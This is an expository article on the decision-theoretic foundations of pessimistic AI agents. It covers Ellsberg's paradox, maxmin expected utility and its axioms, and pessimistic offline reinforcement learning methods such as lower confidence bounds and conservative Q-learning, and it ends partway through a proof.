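# Decision-theoretic foundations for pessimistic and conservative AI agents

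## Choosing without known probabilities, and learning from fixed data

A pessimistic agent ranks its options by how well each does under the worst model consistent with its evidence. A model here is a full description of how actions lead to outcomes and rewards, which may be false. In machine learning, programs that learn from a fixed record of past decisions are prone to overrate actions that the record barely covers, and pessimistic rules correct for this with provable guarantees. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how to choose when nobody knows the probabilities. Some of the rules they proposed also focus on the worst case: maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, the statistician Leonard Savage's minimax regret, and parts of robust Bayesian analysis.

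These rules are similar but distinct, and each has known drawbacks. Some can make an agent reject every available action or abandon a plan halfway through. Whether anyone should build an AI agent that follows one of these rules depends on the details, which take a few terms to describe.

### Options, models and priors

Decision theorists call an option an act, meaning a function that assigns a consequence to each state the world might be in. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leaves you dry but encumbered if it rains, and just encumbered if it doesn't. A utility function assigns a number to each consequence, with higher numbers for better consequences. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the states.

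Often the probabilities are themselves in doubt. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, handle this with two layers. A parameter $\theta$ picks out one model, and within that model an option $d$ has an expected utility $U(d \mid \theta)$. A prior $\pi$ then gives each model a probability. With finitely many models, the overall score of an option is

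$$\sum_{\theta} \pi(\theta)\, U(d \mid \theta).$$

An agent that picks the option with the highest score, as a standard Bayesian does, is ambiguity-neutral. When data arrive, the Bayesian multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the results to sum to one.

The two layers let Hansen and Sargent separate three kinds of doubt. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities, as with a fair die. Ambiguity means not knowing what weights to put on the models. Misspecification means the models give flawed probabilities, in ways nobody has written down. Pessimism handles ambiguity more easily than misspecification, because a worst case taken over a list of models doesn't protect against a model missing from the list.

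An agent that cannot settle on one prior can use a set of priors (also called a credal set), which contains all the probability distributions it treats as admissible. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, an agent that learns $E$ updates every distribution in the set that gave $E$ a positive probability, and the updated distributions form its new state of belief. Each option then has a range of expected utilities instead of a single value. These ranges can overlap, so the agent needs a further rule to choose between options.

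### Ellsberg's urn

Savage's 1954 theory seemed to make sets of priors unnecessary. He proved that anyone whose preferences obey his postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single prior, however little they know about frequencies. The result depends heavily on the sure-thing principle: if two options pay the same amount in some state, the size of that payment should not affect which option you prefer.

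In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a case in which many people break this principle. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells you. Someone will draw one ball, and you may choose between bets with these payoffs in dollars:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
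| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. A very common response was to choose I over II and IV over III. Bets III and IV are the same as I and II, respectively, except that they pay 100 dollars more if the ball is yellow. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV.

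No single prior produces both choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and suppose winning 100 dollars has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0. Preferring I to II requires $r > b$, but preferring IV to III requires $b + y > r + y$, so $b > r$.

Bets I and IV have known chances of winning, one third and two thirds. The probability $\lambda$ of drawing black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so bet II wins with a probability between 0 and 2/3 and bet III with one between 1/3 and 1. Preferring options with known probabilities to similar options without them is called ambiguity aversion. A Bayesian who treats black and yellow alike will give each a probability of one third and be indifferent within each pair. Someone who compares the lowest winning probabilities will prefer I to II (1/3 against 0) and IV to III (2/3 against 1/3), as people usually do.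 This comparison is the basic idea of maxmin expected utility, which takes the worst case over probabilities. Someone who instead looked only at the worst possible draw would have no preference, as Ellsberg noted, because all four bets can pay nothing.

Ellsberg attributed the difference to the quality of people's information, which he thought depended on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". Even a large body of evidence can therefore be ambiguous if its parts conflict. He also tried a version with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people preferred to draw from the known urn whichever colour they were betting on. Seeing an evenly split sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn only somewhat reduced their reluctance to draw from it.

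Ellsberg's paper is a poor guide to how common the pattern is, because his questions were hypothetical, he put many of them to fellow theorists, and he ran no controlled experiment. A minority of respondents preferred the ambiguous bets. His stronger evidence was that thoughtful people often stood by their choices after being shown the conflict with Savage's postulates. Savage himself did so when Ellsberg last tested him. Others, including Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to the postulates, and Howard Raiffa thought people needed more training in them. Even so, there is a stable and deliberate way of choosing that no single prior can reproduce. Whether choosing this way is a mistake is a separate question, and it is harder to answer because these preferences can change when someone reveals partial information about the ball's colour before the choice.

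### Learning from a fixed dataset

Small samples also drive the machine-learning side of the subject. In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a policy $\pi$ (the letter now stands for a policy and no longer for a prior) is the total reward it earns on average,

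$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the vocabulary of decision theory, the policy is the option, its value is its expected utility, and the transition probabilities together with the rewards make up the model.

Most reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why this fails for clinical trials, online teaching or customer relations. There are no accurate simulators of patients or students, and an algorithm that experiments on real ones can do harm, especially early on, when it has learned the least. Offline learning instead uses a fixed dataset and collects no more data during training. Each record contains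 a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The data come from an earlier policy, such as a hospital's ordinary practice, and the learner had no control over which actions that policy took.

Two difficulties follow, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call distribution shift and limited coverage. A good new policy may bring about situations in very different proportions from those in the data, and some combinations of state and action may hardly occur in the data at all. Coverage is how well the dataset represents the situations and actions that a given policy would produce. The usual measure is a ratio. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d^{D}(s,a)$ be the share of the data which that pair makes up. Then

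$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the data match the policy exactly. If a policy spends half its time on a pair that makes up one per cent of the data, the ratio is at least 50. If the policy ever takes an action that was never tried in that state, the ratio is infinite. A small ratio therefore means good coverage, and Chen and colleagues describe a ratio near 1 for the best policy as close to expert data.

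The ratio is computed over pairs of states and actions, so it can be far smaller than a ratio computed over whole histories. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where the old policy picked its actions at random. If a new policy always chooses the first action, the ratio is 2, because half the data concern that action. But the old policy would have chosen the first action twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. A method that needs such runs in the log therefore has almost no chance of working here, while there is ample data for a method that only needs enough examples of each action in each state.

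Earlier theory tended to assume that the data covered every policy well. The weaker assumption of single-policy coverage requires good coverage only of the states and actions that one good policy visits. Under this assumption, the data contain little information about many of the alternatives. *A Tutorial* (2025), a plain-language introduction to the theory, explains that algorithms then usually give unrealistically high estimates to state-action pairs that the data represent poorly or not at all.

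If an action never occurs in the data, two models can agree about every recorded event and still disagree about what that action would do. More data of the same kind will not show which model is right. The same problem would arise with Ellsberg's urn if a log of past draws recorded only "red" or "not red". Even with a million entries, no one could work out from the log how many of the balls are black.

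### An agent with two models

Suppose an agent has two models that fit its data equally well, and three options to choose from. Familiar stays close to what the data contain, Novel departs from it, and Defer passes the decision to a person. The payoffs are expected utilities under each model, so they already account for any randomness within that model.

| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
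| Familiar | 70 | 35 |
| Novel | 100 | 0 |
| Defer | 45 | 45 |

Let $p$ be the probability of model 1. An ambiguity-neutral agent compares $70p + 35(1-p) = 35 + 35p$ for Familiar, $100p$ for Novel, and 45 for Defer. It is indifferent between Defer and Familiar when $35 + 35p = 45$, at $p = 2/7$ (about 0.29), and between Familiar and Novel when $100p = 35 + 35p$, at $p = 7/13$ (about 0.54). It defers below 0.29, takes Familiar between 0.29 and 0.54, and takes Novel above 0.54.

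The problem is that $p$ comes entirely from the prior. Both models gave the data the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both priors by the same factor, which cancels and leaves $p$ at its prior value. Two engineers could train on identical data, one starting from $p = 0.5$ and the other from $p = 0.6$. The first would get an agent that takes Familiar (52.5 against 50 for Novel), and the second would get one that takes Novel (60 against 56). Nothing in the data would show that either engineer was wrong.

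This sometimes does no harm: if other evidence confined $p$ to the range from 0.3 to 0.5, Familiar would be the best choice under every admissible prior. But if $p$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, reasonable rules select different options from the table. Maxmin selects Defer, which has the highest minimum payoff. Minimax regret selects Familiar, which has the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available option. Averaging selects Novel if the agent's initial estimate of $p$ is above 0.54.

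### Three things called caution

The word "cautious", which people would probably apply to the agent that defers, covers at least three different attitudes, and in practice an agent can have one without the others.

Risk aversion concerns known probabilities. For example, a fair coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing is worth 50 dollars on average, but a person whose utility is the square root of the money would rather take 45 dollars for certain, because $\sqrt{45}$ is about 6.7 and the toss has an expected utility of 5. Under expected utility theory, the shape of the utility function completely determines a person's attitude to risk. Laeven and Stadje (2024), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, follow earlier work that objects to this, arguing that how much people value extra money and how they feel about chance are different things. Their theory has separate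 components for attitudes to wealth, risk and ambiguity.

Ambiguity aversion concerns unknown probabilities, and no amount of risk aversion can reproduce it. The four bets in Ellsberg's urn example involve only two prizes, so any utility function that ranks 100 dollars above nothing leads to the same pair of contradictory inequalities.

A heavy penalty on bad outcomes is different from both of these. Suppose Novel is a disaster under model 2, with a payoff of −200 instead of 0. Novel is now worth $300p - 200$, and an ambiguity-neutral agent will not choose it until $p$ passes 0.89. That agent will look very careful, but it is still an ordinary Bayesian with one prior. Anyone who mainly fears disasters can get a good deal of caution by stating how bad they are, without giving up expected utility. The method still needs a value for $p$, which the data in the example cannot supply.

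Making the probability known is one way to tell the attitudes apart. Suppose that, in the original table, a random device that everyone can inspect picks model 1 with probability 0.6. An ambiguity-neutral agent that had already guessed 0.6 still chooses Novel. A heavier penalty on disasters would affect its choice equally before and after the device appeared. A maxmin agent that had been deferring switches to Novel, because its set of priors has shrunk to one member and it no longer has a worse prior to guard against.

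A learning algorithm can combine risk aversion with pessimism about limited data. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) starts with a risk-averse objective, which would penalize variable returns even if the model were fully known, and adds pessimism to account for poor data coverage. With enough data on the relevant states and actions, the added pessimism shrinks towards zero, while the risk aversion doesn't change.

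## How pessimistic algorithms learn from a fixed dataset

### Why the highest estimate misleads

The simplest offline problem, called a bandit problem after the slot machine, has one state and one decision. The options are called arms. The dataset contains past rewards for each arm, and the learner must choose one. The obvious method, called greedy, averages the recorded rewards for each arm and picks the arm with the highest average.

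Suppose one arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and 10,000 recorded rewards. A hundred other arms each have a mean reward of 0 and one recorded reward. Each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the good arm will be very close to 0.5, but the highest of the other hundred estimates will typically be about 2.5. The greedy method will almost certainly pick one of the arms with a mean reward of 0, and another million records of the good arm wouldn't change that.

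Each of those hundred estimates is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces bias. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, because the same noise determines both which arm the learner picks and how wrong that arm's estimate is. Arms with few samples have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to rank highest by luck. They are just as likely to be badly underestimated, but then the learner doesn't pick them.

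Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, link the problem to the optimizer's curse from decision analysis. They prove a general bound showing that underestimates do little harm unless they affect every good policy, while a single large overestimate can lead the algorithm to choose a bad one. They also argue that most real tasks are unfavourable to greedy methods, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies have little data behind them. A policy that ranks highest by luck is therefore probably a bad one.

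A learner that could keep experimenting would soon lower its estimate of the overrated arm after trying it and getting disappointing rewards. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an offline learner never gets that correction.

When decisions take several steps, errors also spread from later states to earlier ones. Many algorithms estimate a Q-function $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy. They calculate it from the value of the next state, often using the highest estimate among the actions available there. If that estimate is too high, so is the estimate for every earlier action that leads to the state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an action that never occurs in the data can keep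 its random initial estimate, which the algorithm then uses if it happens to be the highest.

### The lower-confidence-bound rule

Around 2020, several groups arrived at the same remedy, which is to pick the arm with the highest lower confidence bound. This bound is the arm's estimated reward minus a margin that is larger when less data supports the estimate.

Let $R(a)$ be the true mean reward of arm $a$, $\hat R(a)$ the average of its $n_a$ recorded rewards, and $k$ the number of arms. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, a suitable margin is

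$$m(a) = \sqrt{\frac{2\log(k/\delta)}{n_a}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's true mean then lies within $m(a)$ of its estimate. The designer chooses $\delta$, the acceptable chance that some interval is wrong. The margin grows slightly with $k$ because more arms give more chances for an error, and it halves when the amount of data quadruples.

Here is an example with two arms and $\delta = 0.05$:

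| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rewards | 400 | 25 |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Margin | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Lower confidence bound | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.74 | 1.34 |

A greedy learner picks B, and the lower-confidence-bound rule picks A because A has the higher lower bound. B may well be the better arm, since its average is higher by about one standard error. If B's average stayed at 0.80, the rule would switch to B once B had 66 recorded rewards.

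The proof that this works takes three lines. Write $L(a) = \hat R(a) - m(a)$ for the lower bound, $a^*$ for the best arm and $\hat a$ for the arm that the rule picks. If all the intervals are correct, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(a^*) - R(\hat a) &\le R(a^*) - L(\hat a) \\
&\le R(a^*) - L(a^*) \\
&= R(a^*) - \hat R(a^*) + m(a^*) \;\le\; 2\,m(a^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound. The second holds because the chosen arm has the highest lower bound. The third holds because the best arm's estimate is wrong by at most its margin. So the loss is at most twice the best arm's margin, however little data there are on the other arms.

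For a greedy learner, similar steps give a bound of $m(a^*) + m(\hat a)$, and $\hat a$ may be the arm with the fewest samples. In the example with a hundred worthless arms, the margin is about 0.04 for the good arm and 3.9 for each of the others, so the greedy bound can be as high as 3.94, which is too large to be useful. The pessimistic bound is 0.08. Every other arm is worse by 0.5, so the pessimistic rule must pick the good arm whenever the intervals are correct.

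### Why the data need only cover one good policy

The proof also works with any other arm $a$ in place of $a^*$, so the chosen arm is at most $2m(a)$ worse than $a$, for every $a$ at once. If the best arm has hardly any data, the rule still does nearly as well as the best of the well-sampled arms, but it may do much worse than the best arm. In the two-arm example, if B is the best arm, the theorem only bounds the loss by 1.09.

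The same reasoning applies to policies. Jiang and Xie give a theorem of this kind for large state spaces. With high probability, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - c\,\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$$

for any comparison policy $\pi$ that the data cover. Here $C_\pi$ is the coverage ratio of that policy and $n$ is the number of records. The factor $c$ is the same for every comparison policy. It grows with the largest possible total reward and with the weight given to later rewards, and only slowly with the number of value functions and policies that the learner considers. The theorem also assumes that the value functions on the learner's list are rich enough to describe the problem. Without pessimism, the corresponding theorem replaces $C_\pi$ with the largest coverage ratio of any policy under consideration.

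That difference can be very large. Suppose a treatment programme involves ten successive choices among three drugs, and each sequence of choices leads to a different final state. There are 59,049 sequences, so a hospital with fewer complete records than that has no data on some final states. A method that requires data covering every policy therefore cannot give a useful guarantee, but a pessimistic method requires only enough records of one good sequence.

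Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, rank the usual coverage assumptions by strength and call coverage of a single optimal policy "arguably the weakest assumption needed" for learning the best achievable value accurately. For problems with a finite number $S$ of states, Chen and colleagues present an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with about

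$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

records, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $C$ is a slightly refined coverage ratio for the best policy. The algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. This number of records can be much smaller than the number of transition probabilities in the model, so the learner can find a nearly optimal policy with far too little data to estimate the whole model. The requirement that remains is a real one, though. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if the ratio is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions. He advises practitioners to estimate coverage before deploying anything, and to hold back if it is poor.

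Buckman and colleagues multiply the penalty by a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which sets the degree of pessimism. The two main parts of their bound are the uncertainty about a good policy, multiplied by $1+\alpha$, and the largest uncertainty about any policy, multiplied by $1-\alpha$. The method is greedy when $\alpha$ is 0. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 removes the second part, so coverage of the other policies stops mattering, but it also doubles the first part. They conclude that the best setting is generally in between.

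With very good data, the learner may not need the rewards at all. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad et al., 2021), an early analysis of the lower-confidence-bound rule, found that picking the most-played arm can reach the right answer faster than that rule. If an expert chose the best arm well over half the time, the most common arm in the log is almost certainly the best one, however noisy the rewards are.

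### Pessimistic value iteration

A policy's coverage ratio depends on how the environment behaves, which the learner doesn't know, so the learner cannot calculate a margin for each policy and subtract it. Jin and colleagues' pessimistic value iteration avoids this problem by subtracting a margin at every step.

The method assumes a fixed number of steps $H$, with rewards between 0 and 1, and works backwards from the last step. For step $h$ it calculates

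$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a),$$

$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_{H+1} = 0.$$

The first two terms use the data to estimate the expected immediate reward and the expected value of the next state, and the third is the penalty. The algorithm then raises any negative result to 0 and lowers any result above the largest total reward still possible to that maximum. The learned policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state. Algorithms that explore often add a bonus of the same form, but Jin and colleagues subtract it instead.

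The penalty has to be large enough. With high probability, it must be at least the error in the ordinary estimate for every state, action and step. Jin and colleagues prove that under this condition the loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the best policy $\pi^*$ would encounter. This is the bandit result again, with the margins added up along the best policy's path. States that only bad policies visit don't enter the sum.

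Working backwards also lets uncertainty about later steps affect earlier choices. Suppose one road leads to arm A from the two-arm example and another to arm B, and the data contain 400 trips along each, so both roads are equally well sampled. But if the margins on the arms stay the same, the road to A leads to a value of 0.46 and the road to B to 0.26, so the algorithm takes the road to A.

Later work has mostly improved the penalty. Chen and colleagues describe two common forms for problems with discounted rewards. The simpler one is proportional to $1/\big((1-\gamma)\sqrt{N}\big)$, where $N$ is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the data. The other also uses the estimated variance of the next state's value, so it is smaller where outcomes are predictable. If a pair never occurs, the penalty is at least the largest possible total reward, so the estimate falls to 0. Rashidinejad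 and colleagues used the simpler form. Their proof required a fresh batch of data for every round of the calculation, which wastes data. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues present uses the variance and the full dataset in every round, which gives the sample size above.

Counting doesn't work when there are so many states that most never recur. For that case Jin and colleagues describe each state-action pair by a list of numerical features $\phi(s,a)$ and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The penalty becomes

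$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where the matrix $\Lambda_h$ summarises the features in the data and $\beta$ sets the scale. The penalty is small for a new pair whose features resemble combinations that are common in the data. Neural networks don't satisfy the linear assumption. According to Jiang and Xie, people often use the features in a network's last layer instead, which loses the guarantee.

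### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues found a way to make neural networks pessimistic without calculating any margins. Their method, conservative Q-learning, changes what the network learns to minimise. An ordinary algorithm makes $Q(s,a)$ match a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Conservative Q-learning minimises the squared mismatch plus an extra term,

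$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The first expectation uses states from the dataset $D$ and actions from a distribution $\mu$, which the program keeps adjusting to favour the actions with the highest current values. The second uses the actions in the data, whose frequencies are $\hat\pi_\beta$. Training therefore lowers the values of the actions currently rated highest and raises the values of the recorded actions. If an action is in both groups, the two effects tend to cancel. The constant $\alpha$, which is separate from Buckman and colleagues' parameter, sets the strength of both effects.

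With only the first expectation, and a large enough $\alpha$, the learned $Q$ is a lower bound for every action in every state in the data. Kumar and colleagues considered this bound needlessly low. Adding the second expectation gives up the bound for individual actions but keeps it for the policy's average value in each state. Adding the method to existing programs took fewer than 20 lines of code, and it often achieved two to five times the reward of earlier offline methods. *A Tutorial*, published five years later, still places it among the best-performing offline algorithms.

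Its penalty differs from a lower confidence bound in an important way. Apart from sampling error, the method lowers a policy's value in each state by $\alpha$ times

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

and these reductions add up over future steps. Suppose the data for some state contain one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time. A policy that copies those frequencies gets a penalty of 0. Always taking the common action gives about 0.11, and always taking the rare one gives 9. These numbers are the same whether the rare action occurs ten times or ten thousand times, while a lower confidence bound would shrink the margin by a factor of more than thirty. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there are more data, but someone has to reduce it.

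This suggests that adding poor data could make the method worse, even if all the good data remain, because good actions become a smaller share of the total. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports results consistent with this from two simulated walking and running tasks, where conservative Q-learning did worse as the proportion of random behaviour in a mixture of random and expert data increased. Buckman and colleagues similarly argue that methods that penalise any departure from the recorded behaviour may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data.

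### The worst case over a set of models

A third approach works with whole models. The learner keeps every model that fits the data well enough, evaluates each policy under the model in which that policy does worst, and picks the policy with the best result:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{M\in\mathcal{M}_D} J_M(\pi).$$

Here $J_M(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $M$ is true, and $\mathcal{M}_D$ is the set of models the learner keeps. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) use this formula to describe conservative offline learning in general in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. In their view, the algorithms differ in which models they keep and how strictly they apply the worst case.

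Jiang and Xie explain how to construct the set. Each candidate model assigns a probability to every recorded transition, and its score is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. The learner keeps all models whose scores are within a threshold of the best one. If the true model is on the original list and the threshold is suitable, it stays in the set with high probability. A policy's lowest value across the models in the set is then a lower confidence bound on its real value, and the bandit proof applies with only small changes. The proof does not apply if the true model was never on the list.

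This approach can need less data than pessimistic value iteration. Jiang and Xie show that, with linear features, pessimistic value iteration needs data on every combination of features that the comparison policy encounters. Treating the policy as a whole can require data only on the average of those features. However, this approach is harder to compute, because the worst model may differ for every policy. Jiang and Xie describe a related algorithm that finds the worst value function for the current policy, adjusts the policy, and repeats. It is efficient with linear features, but the alternating optimisation is hard to tune with neural networks. Practical versions instead use ordinary step-by-step updates, for which the guarantee no longer holds.

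### Lower bounds as maxmin

In a bandit, the lower-confidence-bound rule is equivalent to optimizing for the worst case over models. A model of a bandit is a list of mean rewards $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k)$. The confidence intervals limit each mean separately and allow every combination of values within those limits, so the set of models $B$ is a box. In the two-arm example, the box is a rectangle, with arm A's mean between 0.46 and 0.74 and arm B's between 0.26 and 1.34.

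The worst models for A are those with A's mean at 0.46, whatever B's mean is. In general, the lowest value of arm $a$ over the box is the lower end of its own interval, so

$$\max_a\,\min_{\mu\in B}\mu_a \;=\; \max_a L(a),$$

and the same arm achieves both maxima. Picking the highest lower confidence bound is therefore exactly maxmin, with the box as the set of models.

Choosing an arm at random doesn't change this. If the learner picks arm $a$ with probability $p_a$, its worst expected reward is $\sum_a p_a L(a)$, because the box contains a model in which every mean is at its lower bound. This sum is an average of the lower bounds, so it can't be higher than the highest of them.

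In a problem with many steps, the nearest equivalent of a box is a rectangular set, in which the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. This independence lets a planner compute the worst case one step at a time. Jiang and Xie note that pessimistic value iteration closely resembles this calculation.

If the set of models isn't a box, the two rules can disagree. Suppose the learner knows that one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but not which is which. Both arms have a lower bound of 0, so a learner that uses only the lower bounds also values a coin toss between them at 0. But the coin toss has an expected reward of 0.5 under both possible models, so maxmin over those two models ranks it above either arm. Replacing the two models with a box would add a model in which both arms give 0, which the learner has already ruled out.

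## Maxmin expected utility: the axioms behind worst-case choice

Under any single prior, at least one arm is worth as much as that coin toss. If the first arm is the good one with probability $p$, the arms are worth $p$ and $1-p$, so at least one is worth 0.5 or more, and the toss is worth exactly 0.5. An agent that strictly prefers the toss to both arms therefore isn't maximising expected utility under any prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler made a preference for such mixtures an axiom. They proved in 1989 that an agent that satisfies this and a few other axioms ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. Their working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986) contains an earlier version of the proof.

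Learning theorists cite this theorem in support of pessimistic algorithms. How much support it gives depends on what the axioms require and where the set of priors comes from.

### Acts that lead to lotteries

Savage's acts assign a definite consequence to each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead used a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, in which an act $f$ assigns to each state $s$ a lottery $f(s)$, which is a list of outcomes with known probabilities. Economists liken the state to the result of a horse race, which has no agreed odds, and the lottery to a spin of a roulette wheel. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it involves no ambiguity.

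Lotteries make it possible to mix two acts. The mixture of $f$ and $g$ with weight $\alpha$ is the act

$$(\alpha f + (1-\alpha) g)(s) = \alpha f(s) + (1-\alpha) g(s),$$

which in each state gives the agent the lottery $f(s)$ with probability $\alpha$ and $g(s)$ otherwise. The random device runs after the state is settled, as Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) stress in their survey *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*.

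Most axiomatic work on ambiguity doesn't mention statistical models. Hansen and Sargent connect the two by treating each state as a parameter that specifies a model. In the three-option example, model 1 and model 2 become two states, and Novel becomes an act whose lottery has an expected utility of 100 in one state and 0 in the other.

### The six axioms

$f \succsim g$ means that the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$, $f \succ g$ means that it strictly prefers $f$, and $f \sim g$ means that it is indifferent. Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are any acts, and $\alpha$ is any weight strictly between 0 and 1.

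1. Complete and transitive ranking: either $f \succsim g$ or $g \succsim f$, and if $f \succsim g$ and $g \succsim h$, then $f \succsim h$.
2. Continuity: if $f \succ g \succ h$, some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture of them is worse. In symbols, there are $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1 with $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succ g \succ \beta f + (1-\beta)h$.
3. Monotonicity: if $f(s) \succsim g(s)$ in every state $s$, then $f \succsim g$.
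4. Certainty independence: for every constant act $h$, $f \succ g$ if and only if $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succ \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h$.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if $f \sim g$, then $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)g \succsim f$.
6. Non-degeneracy: $f \succ g$ for at least one pair of acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler considered all of these axioms standard except certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. The usual independence axiom is the same as certainty independence, except that $h$ can be any act. Someone who accepts this stronger axiom along with the standard ones must maximise expected utility under a single prior.

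One reason to restrict $h$ to constant acts is that such mixtures are easier to picture. Gilboa and Marinacci compare mixing with a constant act to changing the unit of measurement. It changes $f$ and $g$ in the same way in every state, so it can't offset a weakness that only one of them has.

### How the axioms produce a set of priors

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions over the states such that

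$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

The formula is written for finitely many states, and $u(f(s))$ is the expected utility of the lottery $f(s)$. Convex means the set contains every weighted average of its members, and closed means it includes its boundary, so a lowest value always exists. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. If non-degeneracy also holds, the set $C$ is unique.

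One half of the proof is a routine check that any agent who ranks acts this way satisfies the axioms. The other half constructs a set of priors from preferences alone, and the argument is short when there are only two states.

For constant acts, certainty independence is the usual independence axiom for lotteries, so the agent ranks these acts by expected utility, which fixes $u$. Continuity and monotonicity imply that every act is exactly as good as some constant act. Let $V(x,y)$ be the utility of the constant act that is exactly as good as an act with utility $x$ in state 1 and $y$ in state 2. Certainty independence implies that multiplying both utilities by a positive number multiplies $V$ by that number, and that adding the same amount to both utilities adds that amount to $V$.

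Now let $a = V(1,0)$ and $b = V(0,1)$. If $x \ge y$, the act amounts to a constant $y$ plus $x-y$ units of the bet $(1,0)$. The same reasoning applies with the states reversed, so

$$V(x,y) = \begin{cases} a\,x + (1-a)\,y & \text{if } x \ge y,\\ (1-b)\,x + b\,y & \text{if } y \ge x.\end{cases}$$

The agent therefore treats state 1 as having probability $a$ when the act does better in that state, and $1-b$ when it does worse. Uncertainty aversion implies that $a \le 1-b$. When $a = b$, the bets $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are equally good. An even mixture of them has utility ½ in both states and must be at least as good as either bet, so $a \le ½$. When $a$ and $b$ differ, adding a constant to the worse bet makes the two equally good, and the same argument gives $a + b \le 1$. So $V(x,y)$ is always the lowest value of $px + (1-p)y$ as $p$ ranges from $a$ to $1-b$.

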